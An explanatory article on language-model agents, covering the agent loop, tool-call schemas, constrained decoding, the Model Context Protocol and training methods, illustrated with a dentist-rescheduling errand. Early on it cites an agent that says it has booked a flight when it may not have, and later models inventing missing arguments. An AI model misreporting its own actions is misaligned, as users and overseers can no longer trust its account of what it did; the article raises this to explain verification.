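# Language-model agents that write text, make phone calls, fill in forms and use software tools

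## From producing text to taking actions

A language-model agent is a computer program that uses a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, to carry out tasks as well as write about them. It can look through a calendar, fill in a web form, send an email or speak to a receptionist on the phone. Early research examples date from 2021 and 2022. By late 2026, large technology companies were offering agents to consumers, some by subscription and some for free.

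The language model inside an agent takes in text cut into tokens (short words, parts of longer words and punctuation marks) and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again, building an answer one token at a time. The model's context is all the input available to it when it produces its next output. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines a model as a learned function from a context to an output, where the context may include images or video as well as text.

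A bare language model only produces text. If someone asks it to move a dentist's appointment, it may well reply "Done, you're booked in for Thursday at 4:30", because such replies tend to follow such requests in the text it learned from, but the clinic's diary will not have changed. The model doesn't retain the exchange either, which is why *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as a "stateless text-completion engine". Anything that should carry over to the next output has to be in the next context.

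A model that can act may still say it has done something when it hasn't. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing from the company that makes Claude, gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends by saying it has booked a flight. To find out whether it has, someone must check the airline's database for a reservation.

### The agent loop

Ordinary software lets a language model act. A tool is a function outside the model that this software can run at the model's request, such as one that searches a calendar or dials a number. The model makes the request through a tool call, which is structured output that names the tool and its arguments. The harness is the code around the model that runs tool calls, returns the results and enforces limits. An agent is a language model run in a loop in which it chooses actions, sees their results and chooses again. *Agentic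 Large Language Models* (2026) expresses this as an equation in which an agentic language model equals a language model plus a harness.

One pass through the loop goes like this:

1. The user makes a request. The harness places it in the context, along with standing instructions and a description of the available tools.
2. The model produces an output, which is either text for the user or a tool call.
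3. If the output is a tool call, the harness checks it against whatever limits it enforces and runs the tool.
4. The harness adds the result, or an error message, to the context.
5. The model produces its next output from this longer context, and the cycle repeats.
6. The loop stops when the model produces an answer with no tool call in it, or when the harness reaches a limit on steps, time or money.

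The model does not carry out actions itself. *SkVM* (2026), a paper on moving agents' skills between systems, explains that software called a harness connects the model to its surroundings, and that harnesses differ a good deal. Some provide web search and a full set of file operations, while others offer only basic reading, writing and command execution. The same model can therefore finish a job in one harness and fail at it in another, so claims about what a model can do often depend partly on the software around it.

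There is less agreement about how far the harness should interfere. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* leaves all the reasoning to the model. Its harness restricts what the tools can access but "does not second-guess model outputs". The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) includes a verification and governance layer among the six components of a harness, and makes the harness responsible for detecting, constraining and repairing errors. The difference hardly matters for an agent that only searches documents, but it matters for one that phones strangers and spends money, because a harness without such checks would pass the model's mistakes straight on to the clinic or the bank.

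Rescheduling an appointment illustrates the loop. On Monday morning, a user asks an agent, "Can you move tomorrow's dentist appointment to later in the week, after work?" The agent has a calendar tool, a web browser, a phone line and an email account.

The agent first outputs a tool call to the calendar. The harness runs the call and returns the week's entries, which show a check-up on Tuesday at 10:00 and free time from four o'clock on Thursday and Friday. The agent then opens the clinic's website and finds a form for changing appointments. It fills in the patient's name, date of birth and present appointment, enters Thursday at 16:30 as the preferred new time, and submits the form. The next page has a notice that patients must phone the front desk about changes less than 48 hours ahead. Once the user approves, the agent phones the clinic. The receptionist has nothing on Thursday but offers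 Friday at 16:30, and the agent accepts. Because the clinic now has a web form requesting Thursday and a diary entry for Friday, the agent emails the clinic to confirm Friday and copies in the user. Finally, the agent outputs a message to the user with no tool call, which ends the loop.

Nobody could have written out these steps on Monday morning, because the phone call became necessary only because of a notice on a web page. A fixed script that ended with the form would have left the user without a new appointment. An agent could also make several mistakes on this errand without any sign of trouble. It has to turn "after work" into a time of day, and a receptionist's "Friday" could mean this Friday or the next. Of the four tools, only the calendar lookup is harmless to repeat, since somebody has to deal with a second form, phone call or email.

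### Reasoning and acting in turn

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Princeton University and Google, gave an early description of this loop for language models. Other groups had already connected models to actions. For example, OpenAI's WebGPT, trained on human demonstrations, browsed the web to answer questions in 2021. *ReAct* added written reasoning between the actions and a simple way of describing the loop.

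In their notation an agent at step t receives an observation oₜ and takes an action aₜ according to a policy π(aₜ | cₜ), a rule that gives the probability of each action in a given context. The context is the record of everything so far:

cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

They then enlarge the set of possible actions A by adding L, the set of all pieces of language, so that the agent chooses from A ∪ L. A piece of language chosen this way is a "thought". It has no outside effect and so brings back no observation, but it adds to the context on which later choices depend. In the dental errand, a thought after the notice appears might read "The form won't be enough at such short notice, so I need to phone the desk". Writing this makes a sensible next action more probable.

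The researchers tested the idea by giving PaLM-540B, a large Google model, between one and six worked examples in its prompt, with no further training for the main results. For questions of fact, the model had three actions: search for a Wikipedia page and see its first five sentences, look up the next sentence containing a given string, or finish with an answer. On FEVER, a set of claims to check, interleaved reasoning and acting reached 60.9% accuracy, against 58.9% for acting alone and 56.3% for reasoning alone. On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one page, it scored 27.4%, ahead of acting alone at 25.7% but behind reasoning alone at 29.4%. These differences are modest, but larger ones came from tasks made up mostly of actions. The method's success rate beat that of systems trained on thousands of examples by 34 percentage points in ALFWorld, a text game about household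 chores, and by 10 points in WebShop, a simulated online shop.

Yao and colleagues also read 200 HotpotQA transcripts to see what had gone wrong. Invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of the failures when the model only reasoned, and none when it could also look things up. Of the failures of this interleaved method, 47% were reasoning errors, such as repeatedly generating the same thought and action, and another 23% followed a search that returned nothing useful.

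Researchers disagree about why the method worked. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the scores in settings like ALFWorld to how closely the worked examples resembled the test tasks, and finds no benefit from interleaving thoughts with actions. Even replacing words in the examples with synonyms disrupted the results. This is evidence against the claim that written thoughts gave the model a general ability to plan. It weakens the case for the loop much less, because a model with no search action cannot fetch a page however well it reasons, and developers now train models to use tools, whereas the 2022 experiments relied on a handful of examples.

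### From slots to screens

Computers held task-directed conversations long before language-model agents existed. *Voice Agents* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviews spoken dialogue systems in which separate modules recognised speech, tracked the state of the dialogue, chose the next move, queried a database and synthesised a reply. Designers of form-filling systems listed in advance the pieces of information a task needed, called slots, such as a date or an account number. The system then asked the caller questions until it had a value for each slot. The separate stages made mistakes fairly easy to trace, but each system worked only within its own domain. Booking through Google's older Assistant partly follows this pattern. According to Google's instructions, the user enters a service, a date and a time on the screen before the Assistant contacts the business.

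In May 2018, *Google Duplex* (Leviathan and Matias, 2018) presented a system that phoned real hair salons and restaurants and sounded much like a person, even saying "um". Speech recognition turned the other person's words into text, a neural network trained on anonymised phone conversations produced a reply, and a synthesiser spoke it. The network also used the history of the conversation and details such as the service wanted, which helped it interpret phrases like "OK for 4", where the 4 may be a time or a number of guests. Google trained the understanding component separately for each task, and Leviathan and Matias wrote that Duplex "cannot carry out general conversations". They reported that it completed most of its tasks alone and signalled a human operator when a booking was too unusual.

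General language models removed the need to build a new system for each errand. In June 2023 OpenAI introduced function calling, which lets a developer describe any function to a model and receive a structured request to run it. Models could then use any service for which somebody had written such a function, but many clinics, shops and public offices have only a website and a phone number. In October 2024 Anthropic released a test version of "computer use", which lets a model operate software made for people by working from screenshots and returning mouse clicks and keystrokes. UC Today's *Google's Gemini Task Automation Is Live*, from March 2026, describes Gemini navigating a live app interface it had not been trained on and leaving the final commitment to the user. According to Google's *Task Assistance with Gemini*, on Pixel phones the user watches the agent move through the apps and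 taps to confirm.

### What consumers can use now

Mass-market assistants began making phone calls in the autumn of 2026. Meta tested calling with a limited group in September and in November opened it to all paying US subscribers of its assistant, Muse. *Meta brings Pixel-like Call for Me features to Muse for $20/month* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that subscriptions start at $20 a month, with a $100 tier for heavier use. Muse phones US businesses such as restaurants, insurers and cable companies about reservations and customer-service questions, and it will wait on hold. Among Muse's rivals, Keverenge reports, Grok Bot can also phone private individuals who have consented, while Claude makes phone calls only through add-ons from other companies.

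Google followed on 17 November with *Put Gemini to work for you* (Woodward, 2026), which announced that Tasks in Gemini, the assistant's mode for carrying out errands, was now free in six countries, with further features starting in the United States. *Gemini can now handle task requests for free* (Steele, 2026) lists the countries as the US, Japan, Korea, Canada, Australia and India. Tasks had previously been limited to paying subscribers. It can now phone businesses, schedule appointments and make purchases, and users can give it work by text message or email. The phone calls are available only to US users, in all but five states, according to *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries* (Rijo, 2026). Google Research's *How Google Duplex evolved to also call businesses for you in Gemini* traces the calling feature back to the 2018 Duplex system.

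Woodward, the Google vice president in charge of the Gemini app, gave an example close to the dental errand. He asked Gemini for an early Friday service appointment for the family minivan at one of the two nearest dealerships. According to Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026), Gemini found both on Google Maps, phoned them at the same time, disclosed at once that it was an AI, waited on hold, booked a slot and added it to his calendar, all in under five minutes. This was a real errand involving a calendar, a phone call and a change to someone else's records, but it is a single success chosen by the executive who runs the product, so it does not show how often such errands fail.

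Calling a dentist may be harder for an agent than calling a garage. *Pixel 11 Owners Get Gemini Business Calling* (Chen, 2026) reports that when Google first offered phone calls through Gemini, to Pixel 11 owners in September, the agent could not share health information or complete a payment, and the user had to step in for either. The call could stall if a receptionist asked whether the patient was still taking blood thinners while the user was in a meeting. Steele describes a looser rule for Tasks in November, under which Gemini needs the user's approval before it gives out payment details or private account information.

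## How a model calls a software tool

The dental errand began with a calendar lookup. The model wrote a few dozen tokens in a fixed format to request the lookup, and the harness carried it out. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes this arrangement as a contract in which a developer specifies which operations exist and what inputs they take, and the model determines when to call them.

### A calendar lookup from start to finish

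The developer first writes a definition of the tool, with a name, a description in plain language and a schema, which is a formal description of the arguments the tool accepts. OpenAI and Anthropic both use JSON Schema, a standard for describing data in JSON, a common text format that puts labelled values between curly brackets. In OpenAI's format, a calendar lookup might have this definition:

```json
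{
  "type": "function",
  "name": "list_events",
  "description": "List the entries in the user's calendars between two dates.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "start_date": { "type": "string", "description": "First day, as YYYY-MM-DD" },
      "end_date": { "type": "string", "description": "Last day, as YYYY-MM-DD" },
      "calendar": { "type": "string", "enum": ["all", "personal", "work"] }
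    },
    "required": ["start_date", "end_date", "calendar"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  },
  "strict": true
}
```

This schema requires three arguments and forbids any others. The two dates must be strings (text), and the calendar must be one of the three values listed after `enum`. The descriptions guide the model, but no software enforces them.

The harness places the definition in the context along with the user's request. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, definitions go into the system message, which holds the developer's standing instructions, in a syntax that the model has met in training. The context also needs today's date, since the model can't otherwise work out which day "tomorrow" is. If today is Monday 7 December 2026, the model might output this call:

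```json
{
  "name": "list_events",
  "arguments": { "start_date": "2026-12-07", "end_date": "2026-12-11", "calendar": "all" }
}
```

The harness parses this output, which means turning the text into values that a program can use, and compares those values with the schema. It may also apply rules that the schema leaves out, such as whether the user has given the agent access to the work calendar. Then it runs the developer's code for `list_events`, which might query a calendar company's server. The model never receives that code. It receives only the result, which the harness adds to the context with an identifier linking it to the call:

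```json
[
  { "event_id": "evt_204", "title": "Dentist, check-up", "start": "2026-12-08T10:00" },
  { "event_id": "evt_209", "title": "Project meeting", "start": "2026-12-10T15:00" }
]
```

Later in the errand the receptionist offers Friday at 16:30, and the user's own calendar needs to change as well. A second tool, `move_event`, takes an event identifier and a new starting time:

```json
{
  "name": "move_event",
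  "arguments": { "event_id": "evt_204", "new_start": "2026-12-11T16:30" }
}
```

The only connection between the two calls is the text `evt_204`, which the model copied from the first result.

A call can fail because the model made a mistake. If it swaps the day and the month, for example, it asks for 12 November, which has already passed, and the calendar software rejects the call. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification of a common standard for connecting models to tools, distinguishes protocol errors from tool execution errors. A protocol error means the request itself was faulty, for instance because it named a tool that doesn't exist. Execution errors include a date in the wrong format, a value out of range and a failure in an outside service. The specification recommends passing execution errors back to the model, which can often correct the call and try again.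 Its sample message states that a departure date must be in the future and gives the current date, which the model needs to fix the mistake and wouldn't get from an error code alone.

### Blocking invalid tokens

A model that generates calls without constraints on its output will sometimes leave out a bracket or make up a field. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) reports that an older GPT-4 model scored below 40% on the company's tests of complex schemas, while a newer model with constrained output scored 100%. OpenAI had also trained the newer model to understand complicated schemas, so the constraint doesn't account for the whole difference.

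The technique is constrained decoding. At each step of generation, software works out which tokens could come next without breaking the required format, and blocks all the others. If the model gives token t the probability p(t), the new probability is

p′(t) = p(t) · 1[t allowed] / Σ p(s), summing over all allowed tokens s

The term 1[t allowed] equals 1 for an allowed token and 0 for any other. Dividing by the sum makes the new probabilities add up to 1. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) explains that, in practice, the software sets the raw score of each blocked token to minus infinity before converting the scores to probabilities, which has the same effect.

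Suppose the model has just written `"calendar": "` and is about to fill in the value. To keep the example simple, each possible word is a single token, and the probabilities are invented.

| Next token | p(t) | Allowed | p′(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| `all` | 0.45 | yes | 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75 |
| `personal` | 0.12 | yes | 0.12 / 0.60 = 0.20 |
| `work` | 0.03 | yes | 0.03 / 0.60 = 0.05 |
| `health` | 0.30 | no | 0 |
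| `dentist` | 0.10 | no | 0 |

The constraint prevents the model from naming a calendar that doesn't exist, which it would otherwise do in two calls out of five. One call in four still searches only one calendar, and a search of the personal calendar alone could miss Thursday's project meeting.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, extend the calculation from one token to a whole answer. Let Y* be the correct answer, T tokens long, and let Zₜ be the total probability of the allowed tokens at step t on the way to it. Then

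P_constrained(Y*) = P(Y*) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

If the format permits the correct answer, and the prompt and any reasoning before the answer stay the same, the constraint can't make the correct answer less likely, because no Z is greater than 1.

Wrong answers can also gain probability, and some gain more than the right one. Suppose the user has a calendar called `health-2019` that nobody has used for years, and the schema lists it as a fourth value. The token `health` is now allowed, which brings the allowed total to 0.90 and gives `health` a probability of 0.30/0.90, or one in three. Without the schema, the model would almost always close the quotation marks after `health`. But no calendar has that name, so the only allowed continuation is `-2019`. A third of the calls now search the unused calendar, even if the model gave its full name a probability well below 1% without the schema.

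*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) calls token-by-token masking myopic for this reason. A better target distribution would use the model's own probabilities for complete valid outputs, rescaled to sum to one. In the example, the old calendar would then have a negligible probability. Sampling exactly from that distribution is intractable, so researchers have developed approximations.

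### From schema to allowed tokens

To find the allowed tokens, the software converts the schema into a grammar, which is a set of rules for building valid strings, and then into an automaton. An automaton has states and rules for moving between them as it reads each character. In the calendar example, one state follows the opening quotation mark of the `calendar` value, and from there the automaton accepts only `all`, `personal` or `work`. Another state applies within the `start_date` value, where any text is valid until the closing quotation mark. The schema therefore allows "next Friday", even though the description specifies YYYY-MM-DD. If the decoding software supports patterns, the developer could add one that permits only digits and hyphens in the right places.

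Tokens don't line up with the parts of a schema. A single token may contain a closing quotation mark, a comma and the next opening quotation mark. The software therefore has to trace each token in the vocabulary, character by character, from the current state, which would be slow to redo at every step. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) credits Willard and Louf with treating the task as moves of a finite-state machine over the vocabulary. Their library, Outlines, builds an index for each schema in advance and uses it during generation.

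A finite-state machine stores only its current state, so it can't match brackets nested to an unlimited depth. A pushdown automaton can, because it also keeps a stack, adding an item for each opening bracket and removing one for each closing bracket. XGrammar, another widely used engine, uses a pushdown automaton, which lets it handle programming languages as well as JSON, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*. It works out beforehand which tokens it can accept or reject from the current state alone, so during generation it checks only the few that depend on what came earlier.

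*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) compared Outlines and XGrammar on five small models. Outlines took 2.0 to 4.9 seconds on average to compile a schema, and 19.5 seconds at worst. It slowed generation by 9–13% on four of the models. XGrammar compiled each schema in 4–8 milliseconds and slowed generation by less than 4%.

Agents are harder to serve because the set of tools can change with every request. Li and colleagues simulated this with 100 requests, each offering 500 tools drawn at random from a pool of 1,908. No request could reuse another's complete grammar, but 95.6% of the smaller structures inside the grammars could be reused. Their engine, XGrammar-2, stores these structures and delays some of the compiling until the output requires it. It also lets the model write ordinary text until a tool call begins, then uses the tool's name to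 select the grammar for the arguments. Compilation took about 10 milliseconds, compared with more than 1,000 for the original XGrammar. Chavan's much lower figure for XGrammar comes from compiling one schema at a time. In a full serving system, the new engine was at most 6% slower than generation without constraints.

On these figures, speed is no longer much of a reason to avoid constraints. Incomplete support for schemas is a bigger problem, and *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) found gaps when it tested six systems, including OpenAI's and Gemini's, on 10,000 real schemas. OpenAI's strict mode, which the `"strict": true` line above turns on, requires a schema to forbid extra fields and mark every field as required. To make a field optional, the developer has to allow an empty value, `null`.

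### Whether a fixed format makes answers worse

Developers have long suspected that a model reasons less well when it has to answer in JSON, and Tam and colleagues reported such a drop in 2024. Lee and colleagues tried to separate the effect of requesting a format in the prompt from the effect of blocking tokens during generation. They gave ten models writing tasks and problems in mathematics, science and logic, with and without each of these. For the six open-weight models, which anyone can download, the request alone lowered accuracy on the reasoning problems by 3.9 percentage points on average. Blocking tokens lowered it by another 1.6 points. Most of the loss disappeared when the model first answered freely and then put its answer into the format.

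The newer commercial models in the study lost little or nothing when asked for a format, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast improved slightly on average. GPT-5.4 nano also did well when only asked, but it lost 59 points in mathematics when its output was constrained to XML, an older format that marks up text with tags. So results for one model and format may not carry over to another.

Nguyen and colleagues found no such loss from the constraint itself. They tested open models of up to 32 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and reported that constrained decoding consistently matched or beat free generation when the prompt and the expected format were the same. The largest gains, up to 17.4%, came from schemas that also ruled out impossible answers, for example by requiring exactly four letters.

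Both groups blame the prompt for most of the harm, and they probably disagree about the rest partly because they scored answers differently. When an output broke the format, Lee and colleagues still tried to recover the answer, while Nguyen and colleagues marked an answer wrong if they couldn't extract it in the required form. The stricter rule is closer to tool use, because a harness can't run a call it can't parse. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites another study that used causal inference and found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

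Most of this evidence comes from puzzles and exam questions, which take far more reasoning than a calendar lookup. A lookup needs very little, and an agent can write its reasoning before it starts the call. The concern is greater for small models running on phones or laptops. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that for a model with fewer than 3 billion parameters, following a schema can be a substantial part of the problem. Constraints can also block tool calls. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) points out that if a developer requires all output to follow a JSON schema meant for the final answer, the model may be unable to produce the tokens that open a tool call.

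### Valid calls that do the wrong thing

A schema governs the form of a call. In the dental errand, every one of these mistakes would pass validation:

| Mistake | What the model does | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | Calls `create_event` for Friday instead of `move_event` | The calendar shows two dental appointments |
| Wrong date | Gives `new_start` as 18 December | The user turns up a week late |
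| Invented identifier | Gives `event_id` as `evt_205` | The call fails, or moves somebody else's meeting |
| Missing call | Moves the entry but doesn't email the clinic | The clinic still has a web form asking for Thursday |

In Chavan's experiment, the share of outputs that matched their schemas ranged from 78.6% to 100% across models without constraints, and was 100% for every model with them. Constraints eliminated some errors, such as prices written as text where the schema called for numbers. But one task needed a web search followed by an email, and the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, produced only the search call with or without constraints. This output was valid because the schema required at least one call. Another small model, Llama-3.2-1B, produced both calls under one of the engines, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." The study had only 14 tasks, and its models are far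 smaller than those behind commercial agents, which will make such errors less often. Whatever the model's size, though, constraints only block tokens that would break the schema, so they can't ensure that the output does what the task requires.

Constraining a model's output can introduce errors. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) restricted a model's output to a list of valid tool names and a few special options, such as "None". On one benchmark, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy in selecting tools from 49.5% to 78.1%. On another, a measure of reliability for the smaller Qwen2.5-3B fell from 83.6% to 60.9%, probably because the list made the model more likely to name a tool even when none was suitable.

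Required arguments can similarly lead a model to invent values. If the clinic's form needs a date of birth that the user has never given, and the grammar requires a date, the model can produce valid output only by making one up. Anthropic has warned developers that its small Haiku models may infer missing parameters. The developer can reduce the risk by allowing an empty value or by providing a tool for asking the user a question.

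OpenAI advises developers to leave as little as possible to the model. If the application already knows an order number, its code should supply the number, and the schema shouldn't include it as an argument. Two functions that always run one after the other should be combined. Schemas should also prevent contradictory arguments. For instance, a light switch with separate `on` and `off` arguments lets a model set both to true. In the dental errand, the harness could rebuild the `move_event` schema after the lookup so that `event_id` accepts only the identifiers the calendar has just returned. This would stop the model from inventing an identifier, though it could still pick the wrong one.

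### Calls in parallel, in sequence and as code

One output can contain several calls if none of them depends on another's result. An agent could look up the calendar and the clinic's opening hours together, for example. But it can't look up the dental appointment and move it in the same output, because the call to move it must include the identifier that the lookup returns. Every call that has to wait for an earlier result adds another round trip between the model and the harness.

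OpenAI advises developers to assume that any output may contain several tool calls, and lets them limit the model to one at a time. It recommends this limit for one version of its small GPT-4.1 nano model, which sometimes calls the same tool more than once. Duplicate calls do little harm when the tool only looks something up, but they are a nuisance when it makes a booking. In Woodward's minivan errand, Gemini phoned two dealerships at the same time. That works for asking about free slots, but if each phone call could also make a booking on its own, the customer might end up with two.

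A model can also write its calls as a program. OpenAI offers custom tools that accept free text where ordinary ones take JSON arguments, and its example is a tool that runs Python code. If the harness makes the other tools available as functions inside that environment, the model can write something like this:

```python
events = list_events("2026-12-07", "2026-12-11", "all")
matches = [e for e in events if "dentist" in e["title"].lower()]
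print(matches)
```

The program reads the whole week, but only the entry it prints enters the model's context. This saves a lot of tokens when the calendar has hundreds of entries. A program can also repeat a step for each item in a list or choose between actions without calling the model each time.

A program written by the model is harder for the harness to handle than an ordinary tool call. An ordinary call names one action, which the harness can check before anything happens, but a program may contain many, with arguments that don't exist until it runs. The harness therefore has to check each action as the program reaches it, and run the code in an isolated environment so that it can't affect anything outside it. If the program crashes at its third action, the first two have already happened. OpenAI lets developers attach a grammar to a custom tool, which can keep the text in a required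 format but can't ensure that the program does what the user asked. It recommends simple grammars, partly because its system may reject complex ones.

### Finding one tool among hundreds

Tool definitions take up space in the context. Anthropic's *Tool search* estimates that 50 tools can use 10,000 to 20,000 tokens. At that rate, 500 tools would use 100,000 to 200,000 before the user had asked for anything, and the definitions would have to stay in the context on every pass through the loop. OpenAI bills the definitions as input tokens. Anthropic also reports that models select tools less accurately once more than 30 to 50 are loaded, and OpenAI suggests starting with fewer than 20, though it calls this a soft suggestion.

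The remedy is to let the model search for tools when it needs them. The developer marks most definitions as deferred, which keeps them out of the context at first. The model starts with a search tool and a handful of others. To move the dental appointment, it might search for "change calendar event". The search adds the definition of `move_event` to the context, and the model can then call the tool. In OpenAI's *Tool search*, either OpenAI's servers or the developer's own application can run the search.

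GitHub's *Tool search* describes the feature as on by default in the company's command-line coding assistant, for supported models with enough tools connected to make it worthwhile. Users can keep certain tools permanently loaded, which makes sense for those they use all the time, because searching adds a step. A search can also miss the right tool. If someone has described `move_event` only as "updates a record", a query about appointments may never find it, and the agent may conclude that it can't change the calendar. The agent therefore needs clear descriptions both to find a tool and to use it correctly.

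### The Model Context Protocol

Without a common standard, developers have to write a separate connection between each agent and each service. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 to connect AI applications with outside systems (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). The project announced the current version on 28 July and reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). That figure doesn't measure how many people or working agents use them. The next version is due on 30 March 2027 (Model Context Protocol, *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*, 2026).

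Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) defines three roles. The host is the application the person uses, such as an assistant on a phone, and it manages the model, the conversation and the user's permissions. A server is a program that offers tools. A calendar company might run one. A client is a component inside the host that communicates with exactly one server. In the dental errand, the host would have one client for the calendar and another for email.

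A tool call through MCP goes as follows:

1. The client sends the server a `tools/list` request. The server returns the name, description and input schema of each tool.
2. The host puts these definitions in the model's context, or makes them available to a tool search.
3. The model outputs a tool call. The host checks it and, depending on its rules, asks the user for approval.
4. The client sends the server a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and arguments.
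5. The server validates the arguments, runs the tool and returns a result or an error.
6. The host adds the result to the context, and the model continues.

MCP covers only the exchange between the client and the server. Model output formats can differ between providers, and MCP doesn't guarantee that a call will match its schema, so servers must validate every input.

The full conversation stays with the host, and servers should receive only the information they need. The calendar server, for example, wouldn't receive the emails or any indication that an email server was connected. However, this separation depends partly on the model, because anything it copies from an email into a calendar entry goes to the calendar server.

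The July version removed the opening handshake and the session that used to tie a series of requests together. Each request now carries everything the server needs to interpret it. If a server must keep information between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket, it returns an identifier, which the model includes in later calls, just as it carried `evt_204` from the lookup to the change. Knowing an identifier shouldn't be enough to use it, so the specification advises servers that require a login to check the caller's authorization every time.

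A server can also reply with a request for more input before it completes a call. The host puts the question to the user, and the client sends the original call again with the answer attached. A clinic's server could request a date of birth this way, so the model wouldn't have to guess it. Supabase, a database company, welcomed the feature as a way to confirm the cost of a new project with the user, or to check before running a query that would delete data.

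The specification's rules on permission are stricter for servers than for hosts. Servers must control access to their tools and limit how often anyone can call them. Hosts *should* show users the inputs to a tool before sending them, ask for confirmation of sensitive operations and always let a person refuse a call. In technical standards, "should" marks a strong recommendation rather than a requirement, so a host that moved the dental appointment without asking anyone could still comply with the protocol.

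## How models learn when and how to use tools

Constrained decoding can force a tool call into the right form, but a model learns whether to call a tool, which one to choose and what arguments to give it largely through training. The text a language model first learns from contains few tool calls, so developers train it further in one or more of three ways. They can have the model add calls to ordinary text and train it on the calls that help it predict what follows, train it to imitate recorded sequences of calls and results, or let it attempt tasks in simulated applications and reward the attempts that succeed.

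### Calls that help predict the text

Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, taught a model to use tools from only a handful of written examples per tool. The model was GPT-J, with 6.7 billion parameters, and the tools were a calculator, a calendar that returned today's date, a Wikipedia search, a translator and a question-answering system. GPT-J labelled its own training data:

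1. Software shows the model the examples and a passage of web text, and finds the positions where the model gives a high probability to starting a call.
2. The model writes several possible calls for each position.
3. Software runs every call and records the result.
4. Software keeps a call only if the result makes the next few words easier to predict.

The last step relies on the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text. For a call at position i, the loss is

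L(z) = −Σ wⱼ₋ᵢ · log p(xⱼ | z, x₁, …, xⱼ₋₁), summing over tokens from position i onwards

Here xⱼ is the passage's jth token, log is the natural logarithm, and z is extra text placed in front of the passage. The weights w start at one third and fall to zero after five tokens, so only the words just after the call count. Schick and colleagues compare two losses:

- L⁺ is the loss when z contains the call and its result.
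- L⁻ is the loss when z is empty or when z contains the call without its result, whichever is smaller.

They keep the call if L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ, where τ is a threshold. L⁻ includes the call without its result because the wording of a call can itself be a hint, and they want to find calls whose results help.

One of their passages reads "Out of 1400 participants, 400 (or 29%) passed the test." Just before `29`, the model might propose dividing 400 by 1400, for which the calculator returns 0.29. Suppose the call affects only the probability of `29`, which has a weight of one third, and the next four tokens always add 0.40 to the loss. With invented probabilities, the losses are:

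| Text in front of the passage | Probability of `29` | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.02 | 0.40 + 3.91/3 = 1.70 |
| The call without its result | 0.03 | 0.40 + 3.51/3 = 1.57 |
| The call with its result | 0.90 | 0.40 + 0.11/3 = 0.44 |

L⁻ is 1.57 and L⁺ is 0.44, a difference of 1.13, so the call passes a threshold of 1.0 but not one of 2.0. Subtracting 400 from 1400 would also be correct arithmetic, but the answer wouldn't help predict `29`, so the software would discard that call. The number of calculator examples that passed fell from 3,680 at a threshold of 0.5 to 994 at 1.0 and 138 at 2.0.

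The researchers then put the surviving calls back into the text and trained GPT-J on it in the usual way. On three tests of completing factual statements, the resulting model beat the best version of GPT-J without tools by 5.2 to 18.6 percentage points. It also beat GPT-3, which is about 25 times larger.

This method can teach a model to look things up, but not to move a dental appointment, because moving one doesn't make the next words of a web page easier to predict. The software also has to run every proposed tool call before selecting which ones to keep, which is harmless when the tool is a calculator but not when it makes real phone calls. Schick and colleagues allowed at most one tool call per input in their tests, whereas most errands need several.

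### Imitating recorded sequences

A recorded sequence covers a whole task, including the user's request, every tool call and its result, and the final message. People can produce these records, as they did for WebGPT, but the work is slow. Many developers now generate them by running a model in simulated applications.

Fei, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *StateForge*, built 544 such applications, with about 51 tools in each. To create a task, their software starts an application in a known state S₀, runs a chain of tool calls that ends in another state S_g, and stores the difference:

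Δ = Diff(S₀, S_g)

In a calendar, Δ might be a new start time for one appointment. The researchers then generate a request for exactly this change, so they know the task is possible. A model attempts the task several times without access to Δ or the original calls.

An attempt enters the training data only if it makes every change in Δ and no others. If the software only checked that each call ran without an error, it would accept an attempt that updated Bob's address when the user had asked to update Alice's. If it required the same calls as the original chain, it would reject an attempt that reached the right result with different calls. Fei and colleagues then select the most efficient of the attempts that pass. *Davinci-Tool* (2026) also accepts a recorded attempt only after checking its outcome.

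Fei and colleagues also vary the conditions. In some attempts the agent receives the whole request at once, and in others it receives the request in stages. In a third group the software interferes, for instance by undoing a change the agent has made, and the agent has to repair the damage. Records of these repairs are useful because a trained agent will make its own mistakes. Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues (2026), in *StateAlign*, point out that such a mistake can put the agent in a situation that none of the demonstrations cover.

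During training, the model receives the whole sequence as context, but only the tokens that an agent would have to write count towards the loss:

L = −Σ mₜ · log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The mask mₜ is 1 for those tokens and 0 for all others. In the dental errand, it is 1 for the calls to `list_events` and `move_event` and the messages to the user, and 0 for the request, the tool definitions and the calendar entries. If it were 1 for the calendar entries, the model would also learn to make them up. Fei and colleagues turn each of the agent's turns into a separate example and compute the loss only on that turn, which gave them 34,782 examples from 1,697 tasks.

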